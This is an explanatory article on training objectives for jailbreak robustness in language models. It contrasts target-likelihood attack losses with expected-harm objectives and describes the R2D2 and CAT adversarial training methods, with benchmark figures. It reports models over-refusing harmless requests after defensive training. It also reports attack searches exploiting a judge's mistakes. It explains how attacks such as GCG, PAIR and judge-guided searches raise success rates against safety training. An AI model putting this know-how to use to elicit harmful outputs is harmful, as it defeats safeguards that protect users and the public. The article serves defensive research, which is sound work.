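# Training objectives for jailbreak robustness in language models and how attack and defence losses relate

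## What is a jailbreak, and how is a model trained to resist one?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce a harmful answer that its developers trained it to withhold. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it, and some of what they learn could help someone cause harm. Before release, developers therefore train the model further, on example conversations and human ratings of its answers, to refuse dangerous requests. This training mostly leaves the dangerous knowledge in place but makes the model less likely to use it. Rewording the request or adding other text around it can make the model likely to use that knowledge again.

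The newest models resist single jailbreak attempts fairly well. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, an attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try again, and patient experts tend to succeed. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), its testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. However, the expert time this took was rising for some models.

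Developers often put filters around the model. The main defence inside the model is adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to make the current model fail. Almost all state-of-the-art models are trained this way, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. So the probability of a whole response is a product. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

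$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, "can't" 0.5 after "I", and "help" 0.9 after "I can't", then the three-token response "I can't help" has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. Its negative log likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.02. Because logarithms turn products into sums, this is also the sum of the tokens' separate contributions, 0.22 + 0.69 + 0.11. The negative log likelihood is zero for a response that the model is certain to give, and it rises as the response becomes less likely. If a change to the prompt cuts the probability of "can't" from 0.5 to 0.05, the probability of the whole response falls to 0.036 and its negative log likelihood rises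 to 3.32. Much of language-model training adjusts the weights to lower the negative log likelihood of texts that the developer wants.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. A response of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about $10^{-23}$. Any particular long answer, harmful or harmless, is therefore very unlikely to appear word for word, so one usually cares about the combined probability of all the answers of a certain kind.

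### What counts as a successful attack

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, start from a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker transforms it into a different prompt, and the model responds to that. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, which is a model or rule that decides whether a response is harmful, finds that the response fulfils the original request. The judge does not see the jailbreak prompt, because the transformation may have altered the wording so much that the intent no longer shows. (Judges also make mistakes, and two of them can disagree badly about the same attack.)

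Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains at least one response that the judge counts as harmful. Because ASR is measured per request rather than per response, more tries can raise it without any improvement in the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the simplest case. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries.

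A defender could reduce ASR to zero by making the model refuse everything. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a robustness figure means little without some measure of it. The index that accompanies Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tested for a subtler form of over-refusal, in which a model learns to refuse a request because of its phrasing. They wrote 40 harmless queries with the same grammar as the harmful requests in a standard benchmark, gave them to their trained models, and counted the refusals by hand.

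### What the attacker can see and change

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and what they can change. A white-box attacker, such as someone who has downloaded an open model, has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would raise or lower any chosen quantity. A black-box attacker, such as an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot, sees only the model's replies, but can still reword the prompt after each refusal or practise on another model whose weights are public.

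Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, justify testing a defence against white-box attackers even if the model will only be available through a website. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography: a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. White-box access also permits the strongest attacks, at least in principle, so it gives the lowest estimate of a defence's robustness.

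Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and does all further computation on those numbers. A text attack has to use actual tokens, while a continuous attack makes small changes to the embeddings or to the model's later activations. The result usually doesn't correspond to any word, and a chatbot user can't type it as input.

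Continuous attacks are still useful because finding them takes little computation. Embeddings vary smoothly, so a gradient gives a direction in which to move them. Text has no such directions, and searching it is slow because ten free tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about $10^{45}$ combinations. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best attacks on real systems still mix automated search with manual work. Xhonneux and colleagues, working with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, found that an altered training example took about 128 times less computation with a continuous attack than with the text-based method they compared it to, and that a whole training run took 299 times less. Resistance to inputs that nobody can type does not necessarily carry over to inputs that people can type, but in their experiments it did for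 the three text attacks they tried.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The method comes from image classification. Researchers had noticed that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make a classifier label it wrongly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem like this:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

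In the formula, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $L$ is a loss that is large when the model does badly, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes to the image (for instance, all those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount). The inner step attacks the model by holding the weights fixed and searching for the change $\delta$ that increases the loss the most. The outer step keeps that change and updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, averaged over the training data. Both steps then repeat, with a new attack each round because the previous one was computed for the old weights.

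If the largest loss over all of $S$ is small, no permitted change can fool the model, including changes found by methods nobody has invented yet. This guarantee depends on the inner step finding the worst case, but in practice the inner step is a search that could miss it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points on a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the search finds the worst case. Against the strongest attacks they tested, their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs. They took these results as a sign that secure networks were within reach. Eight years later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still described robustness to small, bounded changes as largely unsolved, and called it a "toy" problem compared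 with the one that language models pose.

### Why training uses a surrogate loss

The $L$ in the formula is a substitute for the number the owner of a classifier cares about, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) explains that nobody trains on that number directly because it is discontinuous. A small change to a weight almost always leaves the label as it was, so the slope is zero and can't be used to decide which way to adjust the weight. At the rare points where the label flips, the number jumps.

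Practitioners therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that replaces the yes-or-no outcome. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative log likelihood of the correct label. This substitution is safe for ordinary training because the surrogate is an upper bound on the error. If the classifier picks a wrong label, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 1 (with logarithms to base two). So if the loss is close to zero on every example, the classifier makes no mistakes on them.

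### Where language models differ

An image classifier has one right answer for each picture and a short list of wrong ones, and it always gives the same output for the same picture. Hardly any of this applies to language models. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) describe the change as one from label invariance, where a classifier should keep its answer when the input changes slightly, to output safety, where a language model should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt.

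This removes the natural boundary of the set $S$. Limiting the size of the change makes sense for pictures, because a change large enough to turn a cat into a dog also changes the correct label. With jailbreaks, as Rando and colleagues point out, the failure lies in the output, however long or strange the prompt. One marginal exception they note is asking a model to repeat a harmful text the user has supplied, which reveals no interesting weakness. A developer can still choose some $S$ to train on, but the guarantee then covers only the attacks in that set, not all the attacks that people will actually make.

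There is also no single right label, since many differently worded refusals would do, and so would many safe and partly helpful answers. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some responses fall between a refusal and a harmful answer, as when a model agrees to help and then gets everything wrong, and that human raters disagree about what is harmful. The harmful responses are too numerous to list, because the same dangerous advice can come in any order, style or language. Each version has a minute probability, like the 500-token response above, but their combined probability may be substantial. Making one version less likely does not necessarily make the others less likely.

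Because a model's replies can vary randomly, one refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse the same request again. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, without a jailbreak. In their baseline run, a judge built on a larger language model found no harmful answers. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, at a common default setting for randomness, half of the requests produced at least one response that the same procedure counted as harmful. That figure may be too high, since the judge had 100 chances per request to mislabel a response as harmful.

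The quantity that a defender would like to keep low, then, is expected harm: the probability, over the model's own random outputs to a prompt, that a response is harmful. If $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, expected harm is

$$H_\theta(x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, h(y).$$

This sum varies smoothly with the weights, unlike a classifier's error. But it runs over every possible response, too many for any computer to go through, and $h$ comes from a judge rather than a formula. One can estimate the sum by sampling responses and counting the harmful ones, but if a model refuses 999 times in 1,000, the sample will contain very few harmful responses to learn from.

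Attackers and defenders mostly optimise a proxy for harm rather than harm itself. Attackers commonly search for prompts that raise the probability of a target response, a fixed text that is usually the opening of a compliant answer, and defenders commonly train the model to give that same text a low probability. Using the attacker's proxy at least trains the model against the attack it will face, but perhaps against little else. A defender who chooses a different proxy gives up that advantage and needs some reason to think the new proxy tracks harm more closely. For image classifiers, Robey and colleagues concluded that the two sides should optimise different quantities. Does it matter for language models whether attackers and defenders use the same proxy?

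## What does the usual attack loss measure, and what does it miss?

An attack that searches for a prompt to make a target response likely usually does so by lowering the target-likelihood loss, the negative log probability that the model gives to that response. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $t$,

$$\ell(x) = -\log p_\theta(t \mid x).$$

Although $t$ may be a single sentence, its probability is a total over a vast number of complete responses, namely all those that start with $t$:

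$$p_\theta(t \mid x) = \sum_{c} p_\theta(t\,c \mid x),$$

where $c$ runs over every possible continuation. This makes an opening a better target than a full harmful answer, since an attacker doesn't care which full answer appears.

What the attacker does care about is the total probability of all harmful responses. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, call the corresponding loss the oracle objective:

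$$\ell^*(x) = -\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of responses that a judge would count as harmful answers to the request. The sum equals expected harm, so the ideal loss is $-\log H_\theta(x)$. Because the sum is inside the logarithm, it doesn't matter which harmful answers the model gives, and a model that always gave the same one would have an ideal loss of zero. Adding up a separate loss for each harmful answer would give a low total only if all of them were likely at once, which is impossible because their probabilities can't add up to more than one.

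Like expected harm, the ideal loss is impossible to compute exactly. Estimating it is slow because a judge may have to read hundreds of tokens of each sampled response to tell whether it is harmful. But one pass through the model gives the exact probability of a short opening, without sampling or a judge.

It was also reasonable to expect the opening to indicate how the rest of the answer would go, because models tend to continue as they began, and one that has agreed to help will often go on to help. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) treats this tendency as a weakness and proposes training models to return to a refusal from the middle of a harmful answer.

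### Two faults in the loss

Expected harm splits into two parts, depending on whether a harmful response starts with the target:

$$H_\theta(x) = p_\theta(t \mid x)\, q(x) + r(x).$$

In this formula, $q(x)$ is the share of responses starting with $t$ that are harmful, and $r(x)$ is the probability of a harmful response that does not start with $t$. The target-likelihood loss depends on $p_\theta(t \mid x)$ but does not depend on $q$ or $r$.

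Zhu and colleagues call these two faults misspecification and overconstraint. The loss is misspecified because a model can produce the opening and then nothing harmful, in which case $q$ is low. It is overconstrained because it targets one fixed opening, although harmful answers can begin in many ways. If the model rarely starts its answers in that style, the search tries to force an unnatural sentence and misses easier ways to elicit the same content.

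Suppose that an attacker is choosing between two prompts, with these probabilities for the model's response:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Target opening, then harmful content | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Target opening, then harmless content | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Harmful answer with a different opening | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Refusal or other harmless answer | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Target-likelihood loss | 0.51 | 3.00 |
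| Expected harm | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Prompt A gives the target opening a probability of 0.60, so its loss is $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$. Prompt B gives it a probability of only 0.05, for a loss of 3.00. A search guided by this loss would therefore choose A, even though B is almost eight times as likely to produce a harmful answer. The ideal loss is lower for B (0.76) than for A (2.81). Both faults contribute to this mismatch. Under prompt A, eleven out of twelve responses that start with the target are harmless, while nearly all the harm under prompt B comes from responses that start differently.

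The figures are invented, but Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show real cases of both kinds in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. In one attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from Google, the probability of the target opening rose above 60%, but the model then completed its answer harmlessly. In another, on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the search aimed directly at harmful answers. The model began to give them after only small changes in the probability of the opening, and the opening then became less likely again.

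Unlike the surrogate loss for an image classifier, the target-likelihood loss doesn't bound expected harm. Expected harm equals $q$ when the target has probability 1 and $r$ when it has probability 0, and both $q$ and $r can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. So an attacker who reaches a perfect loss may still get no harmful answers, and a model may give harmful answers most of the time even after a defender has made the target impossible.

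### Did a lower loss mean more harm?

Zhu and colleagues checked this by running a standard automated attack on four open models with 50 highly harmful requests and labelling all 800 responses by hand. They counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete answers and unfaithful answers. In an incomplete answer, the model gives the opening and then stops or adds a disclaimer. In an unfaithful answer, it changes the subject, for example by explaining how to plant seeds when asked about planting a bomb, or turns the request into fiction or a joke.

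As the loss fell, direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful answers increased by nearly the same amount. The overall failure rate stayed above 80% however low the loss went.

The models failed the attacker in quite different ways. These are the percentages for each kind of response, as classified by a judge that Zhu and colleagues built and that agreed with their own labels about 92% of the time:

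| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |

The attack had similar success rates on all four models, but it failed for different reasons. Llama 2 mostly refused, while Gemma 2 hardly ever did. In the formula above, the target's probability limited success on Llama 2, and $q$ limited it on Gemma 2. A stronger search should therefore help against Llama 2 and do little against Gemma 2. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern when they strengthened the search. Success doubled on Llama 2, from 13% to 26%, but slipped from 11% to 10% on Gemma 2 and changed by less than four percentage points on the other two models.

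Zhu and colleagues tested whether attacks were failing only because the search hadn't lowered the loss far enough. They started the model's answer with the target opening themselves, which amounts to a loss of zero, and let the model finish. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than before. This is the clearest evidence that the loss is misspecified, because even a better search could not lower it below zero.

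The evidence that the loss is overconstrained is less clear. Llama 3 8B rarely starts its answers in the style of the standard target. When Zhu and colleagues substituted an opening closer to its usual style, the search reached lower losses, but the target was still misspecified, and success rates stayed the same or rose only slightly. Choosing openings separately for each model and request was meant to address both misspecification and overconstraint, and it raised success on Llama 3 8B from 14% to 80% in one setting. The model's apparent resistance therefore depended heavily on the target sentence used in the test.

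Later work supports the main finding. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) tracked the harmfulness of a model's possible outputs during an attack and found that many common optimisation strategies had little effect on it. *ECHO* (2026) compared several signals for guiding a search and reports that using the target's probability led to responses that opened agreeably but lacked the harmful content.

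The loss was probably a better stand-in when attackers first adopted it. Older models mostly either refused or complied, so an attack that got past the refusal usually succeeded. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have since trained newer models to avoid the well-known openings or to recover after giving them. They can't confirm this from outside, but it would explain why Gemma 2 so often starts with the target and then gives a useless answer.

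### Expected harm as the objective

If the opening is a poor proxy, the obvious alternative is to score whole responses. Geisler and colleagues define the strength of an attack as the average score that a judge gives to the model's random responses. Writing $R(y)$ for the judge's score, between 0 and 1, the objective is

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

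An average score is not automatically a probability of anything. It becomes one if the judge is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual frequency of harm: of the responses it scores at 0.8, 80% are harmful. Suppose a judge reads ten responses and gives 0.8 to five of them and 0.2 to the rest. The average is 0.5. If the judge is calibrated, about four of the high-scoring responses and one of the low-scoring ones are harmful, which is five out of ten. In general, replacing $R(y)$ with the probability that $y$ is harmful gives

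$$J(x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, P(\text{harmful} \mid y, x) = P(\text{harmful} \mid x).$$

If the judge is also certain and correct about every response, $R(y)$ equals the 0-or-1 label $h(y)$, and $J(x)$ is the expected harm $H_\theta(x)$ defined earlier. Maximizing $J$ is then equivalent to minimizing the oracle objective of Zhu and colleagues, because the logarithm doesn't change which prompt is best.

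The target-likelihood loss turns out to be a special case of this objective, though a distorted one. A standard identity from reinforcement learning gives the slope of an average score in terms of sampled responses:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Raising the average score means making each sampled response more likely in proportion to its score. (The identity also holds for changes to the model's weights, so defenders can use it to train on a judge's verdict.) If we always use the target response $t$ instead of sampling, and always score it 1, the gradient becomes $\nabla \log p_\theta(t \mid x)$, which is the negative gradient of the target-likelihood loss.

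This is why Geisler and colleagues call the fixed target a biased estimator. Genuine samples would contain the target only as often as the model produces it, which is one time in twenty under prompt B. A judge would score the whole response, so under prompt A it would give low scores to most of the responses that count as complete successes under the fixed target. More computation doesn't reduce the bias, because the substitute sampler returns the same text every time.

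### Consistency

Poorly chosen attack losses were a problem before jailbreaks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences against adversarial inputs and weakened all of them, although nearly all the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. One recurring problem was the choice of loss. The paper recommends a consistent loss, meaning one where a better score always corresponds to a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even an optimiser that always finds the best possible score may produce an attack that fails.

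They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of a loss that is hard to optimise. The distinction fits the two faults fairly well. Overconstraint makes the target-likelihood loss hard to lower, though a better search might in principle overcome that. Misspecification makes the loss inconsistent, which a better search doesn't fix. The two prompts in the table show this inconsistency, since the one with the lower loss is the weaker attack.

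The quality of an attacker's loss matters to defenders because they measure robustness by attacking their own models, and a failed attack is evidence of safety only if the attack was a good one. Tramèr and colleagues found that a poor choice of loss had contributed to the overestimated robustness of several of the thirteen defences they examined.

Similarly, an attack aimed at expected harm instead of the fixed target raised ASR from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that works on the model's internal activations. The older measure had therefore badly overstated the model's robustness.

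However, the 2% and 50% figures cover different requests. The 2% is for 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The 50% is for a subset on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and Geisler and colleagues also gave the search better example responses to start from. With the standard starting responses and all 200 requests, the figure was 23%, still more than ten times the original estimate. A fixed target chosen to suit the model, using the method of Zhu and colleagues, reached 14%. The model had therefore looked more robust than it was, partly because the original target sentence was badly chosen and partly because the target was fixed.

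The same change of objective also raised ASR from 35% to 73% on the ordinary Llama 3 8B, which has only its normal safety training. On Llama 2 7B, it raised ASR from 32% to 56% with one search method and from 17% to 22% with another.

### The price of a better objective

Expected harm is harder to measure than the probability of a sentence, and the estimates are noisy. If the true value is 0.06, an estimate from 100 sampled responses has a typical error of about 0.024. That is enough to tell prompt A from prompt B, but a search mostly compares prompts that differ slightly, and telling 0.06 from 0.05 with any confidence takes thousands of samples. Rare harm is even harder to measure. If a model gives a harmful response one time in 10,000, a sample of 500 will contain no harmful responses about 95% of the time.

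Low probabilities like that matter for a model with millions of users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one response to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 random responses to each, 74% of the requests had produced at least one that the judge counted as harmful. For Olmo 3 7B the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 18%. (Some of these will be the judge's mistakes.)

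They also propose estimating expected harm with fewer samples, using a method called importance sampling. The method draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harm is common, and weights each harmful response by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, a harmful response with a probability of 0.1 in the unsafe version and 0.001 in the real model turns up in a tenth of the samples but counts for only a hundredth each time, so it adds 0.001 to the average, which matches its real probability. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

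This makes expected harm more practical as a measure, but it covers only one wording of one request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a low probability for similar prompts, and a search over prompts would need a new estimate for each one.

Dependence on a judge is a more serious difficulty, I think it is fair to say, than noise, since more samples don't fix it.

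The judge has to be calibrated on the responses that the attack produces, but a search for high scores will favour responses that the judge overrates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that their accuracy under attack often fell close to chance. The judges' errors inflated the success rates of many attacks.

The results of Geisler and colleagues show a sign of the same problem. In some experiments they used one judge to guide the search and another to evaluate it. With the fixed target, where no judge guides the search, success rates on Gemma 1.1 2B were similar under the two judges, at 66% and 58%. When the search optimised the first judge's score, the success rate was 96% according to that judge and 70% according to the other, for responses of the same length. The gap between the judges widened on all five models tested, as would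 be expected if the search had partly learned to exploit the first judge's mistakes. Some of the gain was real, however, because when the second judge evaluated longer responses, success rates were higher than with the fixed target on every model. A judge's score can therefore also be a misspecified objective, though in these experiments it was less badly misspecified than a fixed opening sentence.

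Finally, estimating expected harm takes more computation than scoring a fixed target. Scoring a target takes one pass over a short text, whereas estimating harm means generating whole responses and having a second model read them. In the experiments of Geisler and colleagues, each step of the search took 9.4 times as much computation with one method and 33.3 times as much with another. The extra computation was still worthwhile on the two models where they compared success with running time.

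To reduce computation, they used only a handful of responses per step and did not draw all of them at random. They acknowledge that their estimate is not strictly consistent, even though the objective it approximates is. Computation is a bigger concern in adversarial training, which repeats the inner attack step throughout a training run. That is probably one reason many defences still train against a fixed target, despite its faults.

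## Which losses train a model against that attack?

A defender can run the attacker's search during training, then adjust the weights so that the target becomes unlikely again. The *HarmBench* benchmark paper (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does this, called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). Simpler forms of adversarial training had previously worked poorly on language models. R2D2 takes so much compute that it is now mostly of historical interest, but later methods kept its three-part loss with small changes.

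### The three terms

Let $x'$ be a harmful request after the attack has altered it, $t$ the target response, and $s$ a safe reply, which in R2D2 is a fixed refusal. The training loss is

$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(s \mid x')}_{\text{toward}} \;\; \underbrace{-\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x')\bigr)}_{\text{away}} \;\; \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

where $x_u$ and $y_u$ are an ordinary question and its answer, from a dataset of harmless conversations.

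The toward term is the negative log likelihood of the refusal. It is the only one of the three that limits expected harm. If the model gives the refusal with probability 0.9 and then stops, all other responses share the remaining 0.1, so expected harm can't exceed 0.1. In general,

$$H_\theta(x') \;\le\; 1 - p_\theta(s \mid x') \;\le\; -\log p_\theta(s \mid x').$$

This is the kind of upper bound that makes cross-entropy a safe surrogate for a classifier's error. It has two weaknesses here. It applies only to the altered prompts that the loss is computed on, and it fails if the model refuses and then carries on to answer anyway. (Mazeika and colleagues thought this likely enough to test their judge on such responses.)

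The away term directly lowers the probability of the target, the text that the attack is designed to elicit. This doesn't by itself bound expected harm. The toward term trains the model to shift the displaced probability to safe text.

Without the utility term, a model could minimise the other two terms by refusing every request. The utility term trains the model to give the dataset's answers to harmless prompts that no attack has altered.

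### One training step

R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 altered prompts, each paired with a target. A training step goes like this:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a few rounds of text search on each prompt, to make its target more likely.
3. Compute the toward and away terms on the improved prompts, and the utility term on harmless conversations.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the sum, and return the prompts to the pool.

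Suppose that after the search, the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the target and 0.40 to the refusal on one of the prompts. The toward term is $-\ln 0.40 = 0.92$ and the away term is $-\ln 0.70 = 0.36$. If the update moves the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.45, the toward term falls to 0.80 and the away term to 0.29. When the same prompt comes up again, the search resumes where it stopped, but against the new weights.

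The pool saves a lot of computation. Building one attack from scratch took about 20 minutes on one processor for a model of 7 billion parameters, so 500 steps with eight new attacks each would have needed over 1,300 processor-hours for the attacks alone. With the pool, the whole run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. To keep the prompts varied, R2D2 restarts a fifth of the pool every 50 steps.

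Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to train Mistral 7B, an open model that had not had chat training. The attack used in training then succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the new model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The new model also resisted every attack they tried better than Zephyr 7B, which has the same starting point and similar chat training but no R2D2. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, while Mistral's own chat model scored 6.5.

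The gains were smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as having a second language model rewrite the request. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. R2D2 training cut the average ASR on three small models from 58% to 10%, but two rewriting attacks still succeeded about a fifth of the time, and an attack spread over several turns of conversation worked almost as well as before.

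### Two versions of the away term

Later papers often write the away term as $\log p_\theta(t \mid x')$, which is exactly the attacker's loss with its sign reversed. The HarmBench paper has $-\log(1-p)$. Both fall as the target becomes less likely, but they reward very different things:

| Change in the target's probability | Fall in $\log p$ | Fall in $-\log(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
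| 0.01 to 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 to 0.000001 | 4.6 | 0.0001 |

Once the target is rare, lowering its probability $p$ further barely reduces $-\log(1-p)$. But every further hundredfold cut reduces $\log p$ by another 4.6, as much as the cut from near certainty to 1%. Because $\log p$ has no minimum, training can always lower the total loss by making an already rare target rarer, even if this damages the model's other answers.

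Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues used $\log p$ in continuous adversarial training (CAT), their cheaper successor to R2D2, and ran into this problem. In early experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues saw the away term dominate the loss, and the models it dominated generally stopped answering harmless requests. Too much weight on the toward term caused similar trouble. They therefore added a cut-off $c$ to each. Below the cut-off, a term $L$ becomes

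$$0.999\,c + 0.001\,L,$$

so further progress counts for a thousandth of what it did. (The formula printed in the paper flattens losses above the cut-off instead, but its appendix describes clamping those below, which is the version that would prevent over-optimisation.) For the away term they mostly used $c = -5$. If $L$ is the log probability of the whole target, the reward nearly disappears once that probability falls below about 0.7%. The toward cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a refusal probability of about 61%.

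Xhonneux and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler loss $-\log(1-p)$, which needs no cut-off, but got a considerably worse trade-off. They couldn't find any model that was robust and still had some utility.

They don't explain why, but the target's length may be part of the reason. If an attack makes each token of a 20-token target 80% likely, the whole target has a probability of only $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. At that level, training with the formula hardly changes the model, although the attack has nearly succeeded. Applying the formula to each token separately would avoid this.

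The CAT result doesn't rule out the second version. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used $-\log(1-p)$ for refusal training in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. In one of their models, a Llama 2 7B trained against attacks on its embeddings, ASR under a gradient-guided text search fell from 16.8% to 1.9%, while compliance with harmless requests fell only from 98% to 94%. I would therefore attribute the failure in the CAT experiments to that training set-up rather than to the formula in general.

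### CAT and its results

CAT replaces the text search in the inner step with a continuous attack. The search adds a small vector to each token's embedding, takes ten gradient steps to make the target more likely, and keeps each vector within a fixed length. For the 7-billion-parameter models, this limit was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. The outer step then minimises

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(s \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(t \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u),$$

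where $\delta$ stands for the added vectors, with the cut-offs applied to the first two terms. Seven out of eight training examples are harmless conversations.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open chat models and attacked each with the first 40 requests of the HarmBench test set. GCG is a gradient-guided search over tokens, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request. The table gives ASR in percent before and after CAT, and the share of 40 harmless requests that the trained model answered:

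| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 97.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 95 |
| Zephyr 7B with R2D2, for comparison | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

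Each of the 40 requests accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. Training on perturbed embeddings made all five models much harder to attack with GCG, even though the target was the only part of training that resembled a GCG prompt. Results against PAIR were uneven. CAT on Zephyr did much better than R2D2 (whose figure is 60% in the paper's table but 40% in its text), while Phi-3-mini didn't improve and Mistral barely did.

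They also ran an attack called "simple adaptive", which succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-mini and on none after CAT. The attack's designers developed it against other models, so despite its name, it was not tuned to CAT.

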